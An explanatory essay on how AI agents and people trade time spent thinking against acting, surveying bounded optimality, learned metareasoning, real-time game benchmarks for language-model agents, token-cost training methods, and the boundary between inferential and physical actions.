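They did find the best program for a much simpler machine, a mail sorter that reads postcodes. It can run several neural networks one after another, and it must act when the next letter arrives. Suppose a quick network takes 1 second and is right half the time, while a slow one takes 4 seconds and is right 90% of the time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The quick network alone sorts 45% of letters correctly and the slow one alone sorts 54%. Running the quick one and then the slow one sorts 65% correctly (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 ×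 0.9). The designer can calculate this before installing the machine, which then follows a fixed sequence and does no metareasoning.

In simulations with 40 networks to choose from, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network at the most productive rate of arrival, without extra computing power. Its advantage grew when arrival times varied more.

The designer may not know what deadlines the machine will face. Russell and Subramanian show that a faster machine can make up for this. It runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best ones for two, four and eight seconds, and so on. The first four programs take 15 seconds on the original machine but only 3.75 seconds on one that is four times as fast, so if the deadline arrives after 5 seconds, the agent already has the answer from the eight-second program. A factor of four is enough for any deadline, provided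 that a signal tells the agent when the deadline arrives. Without that signal, the designer has to tell the agent how good an answer to wait for.

Bounded optimality moves the difficult reasoning from the agent to its designer, who usually has more time but can't search through 2^(2²⁶) programs. Russell and Subramanian accept that the strict standard probably can't be met for larger classes of program, and they expect to rely heavily on learning to find good ones. They prove that small errors in learning do limited harm to machines like the mail sorter. For instance, if each learned network is within 0.02 of the best possible one, and the estimates of their quality are accurate to within 0.01, the resulting program is very likely within 0.04 of the optimum.

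### Learning the choice in advance

In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues developed Bayesian metalevel policy search, a method for learning which computations to perform. Like Hay and colleagues, they describe thinking as a metalevel decision problem, but they estimate the value of each computation from two quantities that are easier to calculate, rather than trying to solve the problem exactly.

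Before subtracting costs, the true value lies between the myopic value and the value of perfect information. When there are many unknowns, the value of perfect information can be far too high, so the method also uses the value of knowing only the facts that are relevant to the computation. Its estimate is

w₁ × myopic value + w₂ × value of perfect information + w₃ × value of perfect relevant information − w₄ × cost

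The first three weights are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The fourth is at least 1, because a computation may lead to others that also have a cost. The program tries different weights on many simulated problems and keeps those that earn the most.

The earlier choice between a certain 0.5 and an uncertain option B shows why the mixture helps. After one successful simulation of B, the myopic value of another is zero, so a myopic agent stops. The value of perfect information is about 0.042. If each quantity has a weight of one half, the estimated value of the simulation is about 0.021. This exceeds the simulation's cost of 0.01, with a cost weight of 1, so an agent using the mixture correctly continues.

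The researchers tested the method on three kinds of problem. When the program only had to decide when to stop, it did at most 5.2% worse than the best policy and on average 20% better than the myopic one. When the penalty for computing was low, the true value of computing depended mostly on the value of perfect information. When the penalty was high, the myopic value alone was exactly right, because at most one more step was worth taking.

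In problems with two to five options, the program also had to choose which option to simulate. The average scores, after subtracting the cost of the simulations, were:

| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.660 |
| Blinkered | 0.656 |
| Learned weights | 0.654 |
| Myopic | 0.60 |
| Deep neural network | 0.58 |
| Always compute as much as possible | 0.20 |

The neural network did worse even though it trained on more than five times as many problems. It had to learn from scratch how to value a computation, while the other program had only a few weights to adjust.

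On planning problems small enough to solve exactly, the learned policy reached 98.4% of the best possible score. Across all the planning problems, it scored 0.392 per step, compared with 0.368 for an extended version of the blinkered policy and 0.307 for the myopic policy.

None of these scores includes the time it takes to choose computations. The researchers included it in a further test, where an emergency manager has 24 hours to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. The manager can run weather simulations, each for one city. If a simulation takes t_sim hours and choosing it takes t_MR hours, the manager can run 24 / (t_sim + t_MR) simulations, rounded down.

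Choosing what to simulate took about 1 millisecond with 10 cities and 3 milliseconds with 30, while each simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Even when the researchers assumed that choosing took 3.6 seconds, the manager lost at most one simulation. The learned policy made better decisions than dividing the simulations equally among the cities, especially when there were 30. But equal division is a weak baseline, and a simple rule such as simulating the city with the most uncertain outcome might have come closer to the learned policy.

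The researchers also tried unrealistically fast simulations to find out when metareasoning stops being worthwhile. The learned policy often did better than equal division even when it had time for only half as many simulations. It did worse when a simulation took much less time than choosing one.

### What the training costs

The tornado test doesn't count training time. Training used 1.25 million simulated decisions for the stopping problems and 10,000 for each setting of the problems with several options. An agent facing a single decision would do better to spend that time on the decision itself. *Learning to select computations* therefore recommends the method for problems that recur, where the same training serves many decisions.

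The number of decisions needed to recover the training time is that time divided by the time the learned rule saves on each decision. If training takes ten hours and the rule saves 3 seconds per decision, after subtracting the time it takes to apply, the savings equal the training time after 12,000 decisions. A program that makes one decision a second reaches that number in under four hours, while a person who makes ten a day would need more than three years. Fewer decisions are needed if an hour of training does less harm than an hour of delay in deciding. For example, an emergency service can train its program months before a tornado, when nobody is waiting for an answer.

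Training doesn't remove the regress entirely, because someone has to decide how long to train and on which problems. But they make that decision only once. Even if they train for twice as long as they should, the 10 wasted hours come to only 3 seconds for each of the 12,000 later decisions. The benefit also depends on future problems being like the practice ones. The tornado program trained for 20 cities and also worked with 10 and 30, but its weights might be of little use for a chess position. An agent that faces a new kind of problem only once is still in the situation Selten described, because it has no learned rule for dividing its time and no later decisions over which to spread the time spent finding one.

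## How well do today's AI agents trade thinking time against action?

A language-model agent thinks by writing. *Agent-Omit* (2026), a paper on making such agents more efficient, divides each turn into a thought, an action and an observation. The thought is a chain of reasoning tokens, the action is a step such as running a tool or giving the user a final answer, and the observation is what the environment returns. For example, an agent repairing a program might write 2,000 tokens about which file contains the fault, then issue a command that edits the file. The tokens are inferential actions because they change only the text that the model will read next, while the command is a physical action because it changes the file.

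Most of today's AI agents are trained in environments where nothing changes until the agent has finished reasoning and produced an action. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) calls these environments synchronous. They suit programming, where the files stay the same while the agent thinks. But an agent in a synchronous environment is never worse off for thinking longer, so its training can't teach it when delay is harmful.

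### Games that don't wait

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests language models in three games that advance at a fixed rate. In Freeway, the player crosses lanes of traffic. In Snake, it eats apples that soon disappear, and in Overcooked, it prepares soup with a partner who acts independently. If the agent has no move ready when the game advances, the game uses a default move. The snake continues in the same direction, and the cook stands still.

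The researchers measured time in tokens, so the results don't depend on the hardware. The game advanced one step each time the agent generated 32,000 tokens, or 16,000, 8,000 or 4,000 in the harder settings.

The study compared three agents. The reactive agent used DeepSeek-V3, which answers without extended reasoning, to choose a move at every step. The planning agent used DeepSeek-R1, which reasoned for as long as it took and then issued a series of moves. The third, AgileThinker, ran both models at once. R1 worked continuously on a plan based on the position when it began. Towards the end of each step, V3 read the current position and whatever R1 had written so far, then chose a move.

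The average scores over the three games, at medium difficulty and on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Tokens per step | Reactive | Planning | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

With plenty of time, the planning agent was slightly better than AgileThinker. With little time it was almost useless, because it followed plans made for positions that no longer existed. In one game, the snake moved forward while R1 was reasoning, and the finished plan steered it into a wall. When the researchers held the speed at 8,000 tokens per step and made the games harder, the reactive agent's average score fell from 0.89 to 0.15, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

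Cutting slow reasoning short failed badly. When the researchers stopped R1 after 4,000 tokens at each step, it scored 0.01, mostly because the interrupted reasoning produced no move. In Dean and Boddy's terms, R1 had a one-shot performance profile. AgileThinker makes the same reasoning behave more like an anytime algorithm, since V3 can use an unfinished plan.

The games were slow by human standards. A token took about 0.047 seconds on DeepSeek's own service, so even the fastest setting allowed more than three minutes per move. When the games ran in real time, with six minutes per step, AgileThinker again scored highest in every game. It used more computing than its rivals because it ran two models in parallel. Its advantage disappeared in some harder tests with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2. At 4,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent scored slightly higher in Freeway and clearly higher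 in Overcooked, at 0.52 against 0.45.

The designer sets how much of each step V3 may use, so AgileThinker doesn't decide for itself how long to think. With 8,000 tokens per step, the best setting was about 5,000 tokens in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games.

### Training an agent while the world moves

Schneider and colleagues tried to teach a single model to make this decision itself. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on versions of Frogger and Snake. In Frogger the agent crosses a road between moving cars, and in Snake it collects objects without hitting obstacles. Each game had three training tasks and a fourth used only in the final test. In Frogger, the fourth task was to cross the road and return to the starting square.

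The researchers again measured time in tokens, but allowed far fewer. The tests gave the agent between 400 and 50 tokens before each update of the game. They changed the usual training in three ways:

- The agent practised in games that kept moving, so it lost reward if it thought for too long.
- It received each new position as soon as the game updated, even in the middle of its reasoning. Normally, an agent sees a new position only after it has acted.
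- Training began with 1,600 tokens per update and became faster in stages. For a target of 50 tokens, this meant shortening the interval by about a fifth every 40 training steps.

For comparison, they trained one agent in waiting versions of the same games. They trained another with a fixed limit on its reasoning, equal to the time between updates, so that it always acted in time. They also built a version of AgileThinker from the agent that had trained in the waiting games. The table gives the share of reward that each agent lost when the interval fell from 400 tokens to 50:

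| Agent | Loss on familiar tasks | Loss on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in real time, with all three changes | 18% | 31% |
| Trained with a fixed limit | 43% | 54% |
| AgileThinker | 60% | 52% |
| Trained in a waiting world | at least 97% | at least 97% |

A fifth agent, trained to act without reasoning, earned the same low reward at every speed. Both agents that had learned to reason under time limits did at least as well, even with only 50 tokens between updates.

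The researchers then looked at how the agents failed. These are the results for the new Frogger task, as percentages of games:

| Agent | Won, 400 tokens | Won, 200 tokens | Won, 50 tokens | Lost by acting too late, 50 tokens | Lost by a bad move, 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting world | 49.2 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Fixed limit | 97.2 | 27.8 | 24.2 | 0.0 | 75.8 |
| Real time | 94.6 | 91.8 | 69.3 | 19.0 | 11.7 |

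At 50 tokens, the agent from the waiting world lost every game because a car hit it while it was still reasoning. It never lost by making a bad move. Its failure is close to what Russell and Subramanian call calculative rationality, in which an agent reaches the right decision too late. The agent with a fixed limit always moved in time but often moved into a car. The agent trained in real time made some errors of both kinds and won far more games than either of the others. At 400 tokens, though, the agent with the fixed limit did slightly better.

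To find out which changes to the training mattered, the researchers added them one at a time in Snake. The rewards, out of a maximum of 1, were:

| Training | Familiar, 200 | Familiar, 100 | Familiar, 50 | New, 200 | New, 100 | New, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting world | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Add real-time practice | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Add new positions during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
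| Add gradually rising speed | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Real-time practice accounted for most of the improvement. Seeing new positions during reasoning helped most at the slowest speed, and the gradual increase in speed helped most on familiar tasks at the two faster speeds. On the new task at 50 tokens, those two changes together added only 0.08. Adding the changes in a different order might change the gain measured for each, because the effect of one can depend on which others are already in place.

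The agent learned from lost rewards, without being told, how much the time spent generating tokens mattered, and its behaviour suggests that it learned this fairly well. But each training run ended at the same speed the researchers then used to test the agent, so the results don't show how well an agent trained for one speed would cope if the world suddenly moved faster. The method also requires control over the speed of the environment, which isn't possible in the physical world, and the evidence comes from one small model in simple games.

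### A test that charges only for moves

By contrast, ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games for AI agents, scores moves but not thinking. An agent receives no instructions and has to discover each game's rules and aim by playing. The game changes only when the agent acts. The benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), defines an action as an input that affects the state of the game, and excludes reasoning steps and internal tool calls from the count.

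For each level that an agent completes, its score is based on

(h / a)²

where a is the agent's number of moves and h is the number that a strong human player needed on first meeting the level. If h is 10, an agent that takes 20 moves earns 25% of the credit for the level, and one that takes 100 earns 1%. (The formula caps the credit for beating the human figure.)

Under this formula, an agent should always reason for another million tokens if that saves ten moves, because the tokens don't lower its score. In Russell and Wefald's terms, the time cost is zero and each physical action carries a penalty. Banwait (2026) notes in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* that this favours planning over trial and error.

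Banwait tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first level of one game. The model ran out of moves after 200 to 300 when it received the screen as a grid of numbers. It needed 12 to 24 moves when it received a picture, and 6 when it could also write and run search programs. A typical human needed about 10. Banwait ran only one trial for each condition, and most of the reduction in moves came from presenting the screen in a form the model could interpret, not from longer reasoning. Still, computation outside the game replaced many moves.

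ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, reports the cost of a run separately from the score. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for $26,000 with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness, and that ARC Prize revised five of its published metrics after the launch. Neither score measures how well the model trades thought against action, because two agents that make the same moves get the same score even if one uses a hundred times as many tokens.

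### Teaching a model to use fewer tokens

When someone has to pay for tokens, an agent can think too much even if its world waits. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* builds this cost into training. For a question x, a correct answer y and a chain of reasoning z, the reward is

log P(y | z, x) − log P(y | x) − γ × length(z)

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the model's probability of answering correctly. The last term subtracts a penalty of γ for each token.

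Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 without reasoning, 0.8 after a chain of 50 tokens, and 0.9 after a chain of 100 tokens. With a penalty of 0.01 per token, the short chain's reward is ln(0.8/0.2) − 0.50 ≈ 0.89 and the long chain's is ln(0.9/0.2) − 1.00 ≈ 0.50, so training favours the short chain.

The researchers had the model write four chains for each question, kept those with above-average rewards, and trained the model on them. They repeated this five times. They compared the result with STaR, a similar method that selects chains only by whether the answer is correct:

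| Model | Accuracy, STaR | Accuracy, with a token price | Tokens, STaR | Tokens, with a token price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.4% | 50.1% | 223 | 171 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 63.5% | 215 | 146 |

The trained models used 23% and 32% fewer tokens. The differences in accuracy are about as large as the measurement uncertainty, so the safe conclusion is that using fewer tokens did not hurt accuracy. The models also shortened their reasoning more on easy questions than on hard ones.

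This reward differs from the value of computation in Howard's method, where reasoning has no value unless it might change the choice. If a chain of reasoning raises the model's probability of choosing the right answer from 0.8 to 0.95, it gets a positive reward before the token penalty, even though the chosen answer stays the same. The reward also depends on knowing the correct answer, so the model can't calculate it when a user asks a new question and has to rely on habits it acquired in training.

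### Skipping a thought when an earlier one will do

An agent may not need to reason before every action. A shopping agent that has decided to look for waterproof boots under $80 can follow that plan for several clicks. *When Should Agents Think?* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACE, a training method that looks for thoughts an agent could have skipped.

RACE starts with a successful run and tries removing one thought at a time, beginning with the second turn. Each time, it measures how likely the model still is to choose the actions it took at that turn and all later ones. If none of these likelihoods falls by more than a set threshold, RACE discards the thought. Checking likelihoods takes much less computing than having the model write new actions. The researchers first trained a model on the shortened runs, then continued with reinforcement learning, in which the model also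 learned to end its reasoning immediately at turns where RACE had found a thought unnecessary.

They compared this with ordinary training of the same model, Qwen3.5-9B:

| Task | Success, ordinary | Success, RACE | Reduction in reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science experiments | 74.55% | 73.28% | 32.3% |
| Web shopping | 52.00% | 53.40% | 80.2% |
| Using apps | 65.30% | 65.13% | 46.4% |
| Searching for answers | 35.75% | 35.00% | 62.0% |

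After the full training, the model skipped reasoning on about 70% of turns in the science tasks but only 6% in the search tasks. On the science turns where it did reason, it wrote about twice as much as it had after the first stage of training, so it had learned to concentrate its reasoning on certain turns rather than shortening it on every turn.

RACE doesn't specify how much a thought must improve the result to justify the tokens it uses. Its threshold sets how much a thought must influence the agent's actions to be kept, which isn't the same thing. A thought that makes the agent choose one of two equally good products has a large influence but doesn't improve the result. Some of the results are also hard to rank without knowing how much success a token is worth. When the researchers left out one part of the reinforcement learning, the model used 609 tokens per science task instead of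 1,403, and its success rate fell by only a third of a percentage point.

### Saving thought for later steps

Sometimes an agent has a fixed number of tokens for a whole task, so a long thought now may leave too few for later. In *PORA*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to decide, before each action, whether a model should have a short or a long reasoning allowance. In most of their tests with tools and memory, the short allowance was 128 tokens, the long one was 1,024, and the total for a task of up to 20 rounds was 8,192. An agent that used every allowance in full could have the long one in at most six of 20 rounds.

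To measure how much a long thought helps, the researchers saved the complete state of an unfinished task and had the agent finish it twice from there. The agent first got the short thinking allowance in one run and the long allowance in the other, and then both runs followed the same rule for setting allowances. A long thought might improve the final result, or it might save the agent work by preventing a mistake it would later have to repair.

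The program learns to predict both effects from what the agent has seen so far. It then calculates

U = Q + λG − p₁O − p₂H

and grants the long allowance if U is at least zero. Q is the predicted improvement in the final result and G is the predicted saving in total processing, as a fraction. In the researchers' standard setting, λ is 0.05. O is the extra allowance as a fraction of the remaining tokens, multiplied by the share of rounds still to come after this one. H measures how far the agent would fall short of being able to afford a short thought in every later round. The program learns the prices p₁ and p₂ in training.

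Suppose the agent predicts that a long thought won't change the result but will save 25% of the processing, which adds 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125 to U. Suppose also that O and H are each weighted by 0.05, the value at which training starts. At the beginning of the task, O is about 0.10 and H is zero, so the deduction is 0.005. This is less than the predicted benefit, so the agent should think at length. With 2,048 tokens and ten rounds left, O is about 0.39 and H about 0.02. The deduction is now about 0.02, which is more than the same predicted benefit, so the agent should save its tokens.

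Yan and colleagues compared PORA with the same agent when it always had the short or always had the long allowance. The success rates were:

| Task | Always short | Always long | PORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, key–value store | 74.2% | 73.5% | 77.4% |
| Memory, vector store | 71.0% | 74.8% | 81.3% |
| Memory, running summary | 79.4% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
| Programming | 68.3% | 73.0% | 73.8% |
| Customer service | 70.0% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
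| Mathematics | 91.8% | 95.0% | 95.4% |

The paper emphasises that PORA scored 17 to 33 percentage points higher on the memory tasks than the best existing method, but most of that lead comes from the rest of the agent. On the key–value task, the best existing method scored 44.5%, while PORA's agent scored 74.2% using only short thoughts.

Choosing the allowances well made a smaller difference. PORA's largest gain over the better fixed allowance was ten of 155 questions, on the vector task. It solved one more programming problem and two more mathematics problems than the agent that always thought at length, but did worse than that agent on the summary task. PORA more clearly reduced computation. It used half as many tokens as that agent in programming and made 31% fewer requests to the model in mathematics.

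Two further tests suggest that the predictions contribute to the results. Training the program on results shuffled between states reduced the number of programming problems it solved from 93 to 83. Halving the learned prices lowered success on the vector task from 81.3% to 72.9%, below the score for always thinking at length. However, the programs for the memory tasks were trained on at most two dozen pairs of runs. The method also requires an environment that can return to an earlier state, so it can't collect pairs from actions such as sending a real email.

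### Thinking when the agent should look

A programming agent can use thousands of tokens trying to work out whether a change will pass the tests, when it could find out by running them. More reasoning can at best reveal what follows from the evidence the agent already has, which may not be enough to determine whether the change will pass.

*The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) studied 4,018 runs of agents on software problems and gave each run an overthinking score based on how much the agent relied on reasoning instead of interacting with its environment. Runs with higher scores solved fewer problems. Reasoning models scored nearly three times as high as other models, but success fell more steeply with rising scores among the other models.

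This correlation doesn't show that long reasoning caused the failures, since a difficult problem can lead to both. Some of the correlation may also come from how researchers score overthinking, because the score can count giving up, which is failure by definition. A scoring guide in *ADORA* (2026) gives the highest overthinking scores to agents that issue several actions without waiting for a response, or that finish too early because they are overconfident or have given up.

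*The Danger of Overthinking* reports that running a model twice with low reasoning effort, and keeping the run with the lower overthinking score, solved 27.3% of the problems for $800. This was nearly as good as running it with high effort and cost 43% less. The method only chooses between finished runs, so it doesn't stop an agent from overthinking during one.

Agents can also think too little. In *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink*, Mia and Amini (2026) looked for both over-reasoning and under-reasoning in mathematics problems and in general tasks that require tools. The cases they classed as over-reasoning used more computing without a proportional gain in accuracy, while those classed as under-reasoning were consistently associated with wrong or incomplete answers. A lower token limit would reduce over-reasoning but could make under-reasoning worse.

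### Working before the question arrives

A programming assistant often has access to a user's files long before the user asks about them. *Sleep-time Compute* (2025) proposes using that time, as Horvitz did with continual computation. The model reads the context c in advance and rewrites it as c′, which might include summaries and conclusions likely to be useful. When a question q arrives, the model answers from q and c′, so it has less left to work out.

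According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), doing some of the work before a question arrived reduced the computing needed afterward to about a fifth, for the same accuracy. When several questions concerned the same context, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5. The second saving is smaller because that average includes the work done in advance.

Suppose the preparation takes 10,000 tokens and reduces the work on each question from 5,000 tokens to 1,000. One question then takes 11,000 tokens in total instead of 5,000, although the user waits for only 1,000 of them. Three questions take 13,000 tokens instead of 15,000, and ten take 20,000 instead of 50,000. If the user asks nothing, the agent has wasted 10,000 tokens.

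The *Guide* adds that the method works best when the context makes the questions predictable. Horvitz's rule uses the probability of each future problem to decide what to prepare first. A language model that reads a set of files in advance relies on its general sense of what people ask. The method doesn't require it to estimate those probabilities or decide whether the preparation is worthwhile.

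### Refining only some predictions

The planner in *DeepJEPA* can refine each imagined step up to four times. It can't observe during planning how much another refinement would improve its results, so it instead predicts whether the refinement would reduce the error in the imagined step by more than a tiny fraction.

In five simulated control tasks, four refinements per step never performed better than one. The selective system averaged between 1.00 and 1.26 refinements per step and matched or beat every fixed number of refinements. In an object-pushing task, the share of steps it refined more than once rose from about 1% just before contact to 9% at contact, when small errors matter most.

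The gains in success rate were small, from 0 to 3.3 percentage points. The researchers also chose the best setting for each task using the same results they report, which favours the selective system. Their explanation of why most refinements are useless is better supported, because it follows from a short proof. The planner ranks its imagined plans by predicted cost and keeps the best ones. Suppose the worst plan it keeps has a cost of 5.0 and the best plan it rejects has a cost of 5.2. If a refinement changes every cost by less than 0.1, no rejected plan can overtake a kept one, so the refinement has no effect on the next round of planning, even if it makes the predictions more accurate.

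### Which agents estimate the value of thinking?

PORA is the closest of these systems to Russell and Wefald's theory, which its paper cites. It estimates what a particular thought is worth in the current situation and compares the estimate with a penalty for thinking. It also avoids the single-step assumption, because it values a thought by the result of the whole task. Yan and colleagues describe an earlier system, Re-FORC, that predicts how much reward further reasoning will bring and uses the prediction to decide when to stop. That prediction is a kind of performance profile. *DeepJEPA* also makes an estimate at each step, but it estimates prediction error rather than value to the planner.

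The models trained with RACE or with a penalty per token don't explicitly estimate the value of another token when they run. Their designers judged the reasoning during training, and the models learned when to reason. The same is true of the agent that Schneider and colleagues trained in real time. It may represent something like that value internally, but its success in the games doesn't show that it does.

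A learned habit isn't necessarily worse than an explicit estimate. Under Russell and Subramanian's standard of bounded optimality, only the results of the whole program matter, and a habit saves the time that an estimate would take. But a habit reflects the prices and speeds at the time of training. If tokens became ten times cheaper, a model trained with a penalty of γ on tokens would keep writing short chains until someone retrained it. With PORA, the user can adjust the weight on saved processing without retraining. When Yan and colleagues raised this weight from half to twice its normal value in mathematics, requests fell from 712 to 655, while correct answers stayed between 474 and 476 out of 500.

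PORA's tasks wait while the agent thinks, however, so it hasn't faced the problem that led Dean and Boddy to study deliberation. The agent that best handles a world that changes while it thinks, in Frogger and Snake, does so by habit. To estimate the value of its next thought in those games, an agent would have to predict what the cars will do in the meantime, and that prediction would use some of its 50 tokens.

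## Where does the line between thinking and acting break down?

A programming agent acts when it edits a file and thinks when it writes out its reasoning. Running tests is harder to classify because the agent does it only to learn whether a change works, but the tests may also fill a disk or send an email. We can't settle cases like this without knowing exactly how the theory defines an inferential action.

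### The separation condition

The theory requires that a computation affect the outcome in only two ways: through the resources it uses, chiefly time, and through the physical action the agent later chooses. We can call this the separation condition. Let O(S, r, a) be the outcome when the agent runs computation S, uses resources r and then takes action a. The condition is that for any two computations S and S′,

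O(S, r, a) = O(S′, r, a)

The agent must also value the outcome equally in both cases.

We can test whether a computation meets the condition by imagining another in its place. Suppose a chess program spends ten seconds analysing a knight move and then moves its bishop. Its computation meets the condition because the board and the clock would look exactly the same if it had spent those ten seconds analysing the bishop move and then made the same bishop move.

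Russell and Wefald relied on this condition when they made the cost of a computation depend only on its length. Hay and colleagues use a model of thinking that has the condition built in, because its states include nothing about the outside world that a computation could change. They call the fixed cost of each computation a simplification and credit Harada (1997) with working out when it is valid.

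The condition can hold even if the world changes while the agent thinks. Lin gives the example of a drone, which must work against gravity while it thinks or else drift, so it is always doing something physical. But if it hovers in the same way whichever route it is considering, hovering only adds to the energy used for each second of thought.

The separation condition differs slightly from the usual definition of an inferential action, because some changes inside an agent fail the swap test and some changes outside it pass.

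### Every computation is a physical event

A processor is a physical object, so no computation leaves the world completely alone. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of energy as heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

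The minimum energy that Landauer's bound sets for erasing information is far too small to affect a decision. Suppose a processor draws 500 watts and erases 10¹⁷ bits a second. The bound requires only about 0.0003 watts for this, less than a millionth of the total. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the processor uses 10 cents' worth of electricity an hour, but the energy required by the bound would take about 2,000 years to cost a dollar. The bound also applies to erasing information rather than to calculating, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could in principle do any calculation without erasing anything.

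An agent's total energy use can matter. Sezener points out that a mobile robot's thinking and movement often draw on the same energy. If the processor uses 50 watts and the motors use 200, four minutes of thought drain the battery as much as one minute of driving. Sharing a battery doesn't violate the separation condition, because energy is one of the resources in r.

### Moves that a player makes in order to think

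In the video game Tetris, shapes made of four squares fall one at a time, and the player turns and shifts them to fill complete rows. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, recorded the timing of players' keystrokes. Players turned every type of shape more often than they would have if they had chosen a place for it before touching it and made only the turns needed to fit it there. For a shape with four orientations, that would take between zero and three turns, or 1.5 on average. Players occasionally turned a shape within a tenth of a second of its appearing, before it was fully in view.

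Kirsh and Maglio argue that players turn shapes partly to make their own thinking easier. They call a physical action "epistemic" if its main function is to let the agent reason with less memory, fewer steps or less risk of error. A "pragmatic" action brings the agent closer to its physical goal.

Turning a shape early can help a player identify it sooner. Each shape enters the screen gradually, and different shapes can look the same at first. Turning a shape exposes its hidden part 150 to 300 milliseconds earlier than waiting would. Players were more likely to turn a shape early when neither the visible part nor its column was enough to identify it. None of them reported noticing that different shapes start in different columns, so they had evidently learned this without realising it.

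Turning a shape on the screen is also quicker than imagining the turn. A player can turn a shape by 90 degrees in as little as 100 milliseconds, while Kirsh and Maglio estimate that doing it mentally takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds. Even if choosing the key takes another 200 milliseconds, the physical turn saves 500 to 900 milliseconds, long enough for a shape to fall 2.5 to 4.5 squares at the game's starting speed. The estimate for mental turns is rough because it comes from a pilot test with three players.

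The clearest example is moving a shape to the side wall and back before dropping it, which players did in about 1% of cases. They could check that the shape was in the right column by counting squares on the way. They did this more often when the shape had further to fall, which makes the column harder to judge. Experts dropped shapes from an average of 15.7 squares up, but from an average of 20.1 just after this check.

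Moving a shape to the wall and back passes the swap test. The shape ends up where it would have been if the player had spent the same time thinking, and the only lasting effects are the lost time and a possible change of mind. We can therefore value the move as if it were a computation. Suppose dropping a shape in the wrong column loses 20 points, and checking the column this way first reduces the chance of that from 10% to 1%. The check is worth 0.09 × 20 = 1.8 points, so it is worthwhile if the lost time is worth 1 point. For a shape close to the bottom, the check might reduce the chance only from 2% to 1%, which would make it worth 0.2 points, less than the lost time.

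Most extra turns leave the shape in a new orientation, so they have a physical effect as well. Kirsh and Maglio suggest that a planner could handle this by describing each situation as a pair: the physical state w and the agent's informational state b. Any action x then has a probability of leading to each new pair:

P(w′, b′ | w, b, x)

A pure computation is the special case in which x changes b, while w changes only as it would have done anyway.

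These moves are hard to value. With Howard's method, one can value a piece of information without describing how the agent reasons, but the value of a turn depends on what the player is working out then. Turning a shape half a second after it appears may help a player who is still comparing it with the gaps below, but it won't help one who has already picked a gap. A turn can also serve both purposes at once, so the reason for it is often hard to prove. Later studies of Tetris players have produced conflicting results on whether these moves become more or less common with skill.

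### Sensing, notes and tools

Looking at something can change it, as when a cook opens the oven to check a cake and lets out heat. Looking may also require movement, as when a robot has to drive round a box to see its label. An agent can also seem to be thinking when it is waiting for evidence. Schut and Wooldridge describe this problem in MYCIN, an early program that gave advice on infectious diseases. If a test on a specimen took 48 hours, MYCIN couldn't reach a decision until it was finished, and more computing would not have shortened the wait. Doctors often have to act sooner, on the first signs of bacterial growth.

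Written notes are an easier case. Someone who writes down an intermediate result in a long multiplication changes a piece of paper, but uses it as they would use their memory. If nobody else reads the notes and they don't get lost, we can treat the person and the notepad together as the agent, so that writing a note counts as an internal change.

Tool calls by AI agents can fall on either side of the line. Asking a calculator for a square root passes the swap test, but running a script that reads a file and then deletes it doesn't. In *Correct Answers, Closed Gates*, Song, Peng and colleagues (2026) present SolveBind, a system for agents that operate apps and websites. In its design, they weigh reasoning, observation and tool use by what they contribute to later decisions, but they note that these are "not all purely internal computations", because a tool may act on the screen as well as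 return information. They therefore distinguish calling a tool from the interactions that the call produces.

A designer can sometimes make a tool call count as an inferential action. If a programming agent runs its tests on a disposable copy of the database with email switched off, the tests affect the outcome only through the computing time they use and what the agent does with the results. The same command run on the live database is a physical action.

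### When others can see or predict the thinking

If a poker player acts immediately on very good and very bad hands and stops to think only about middling ones, an observant opponent can infer from a pause that the hand is middling. If thinking improves the player's choice by 4 chips on average, but the opponent gains 6 from the pause, the player loses a net 2 chips by thinking, even if there is no time limit.

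If the opponent can see only the length of the pause, the player can add this loss to the time cost. But the loss also depends on the player's habits. A player who waits ten seconds before every move reveals nothing by waiting, and so keeps the 4 chips. Cryptographers can use the same remedy by writing programs that take the same time whatever the secret key is. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could otherwise work out the key by timing the calculations that used it.

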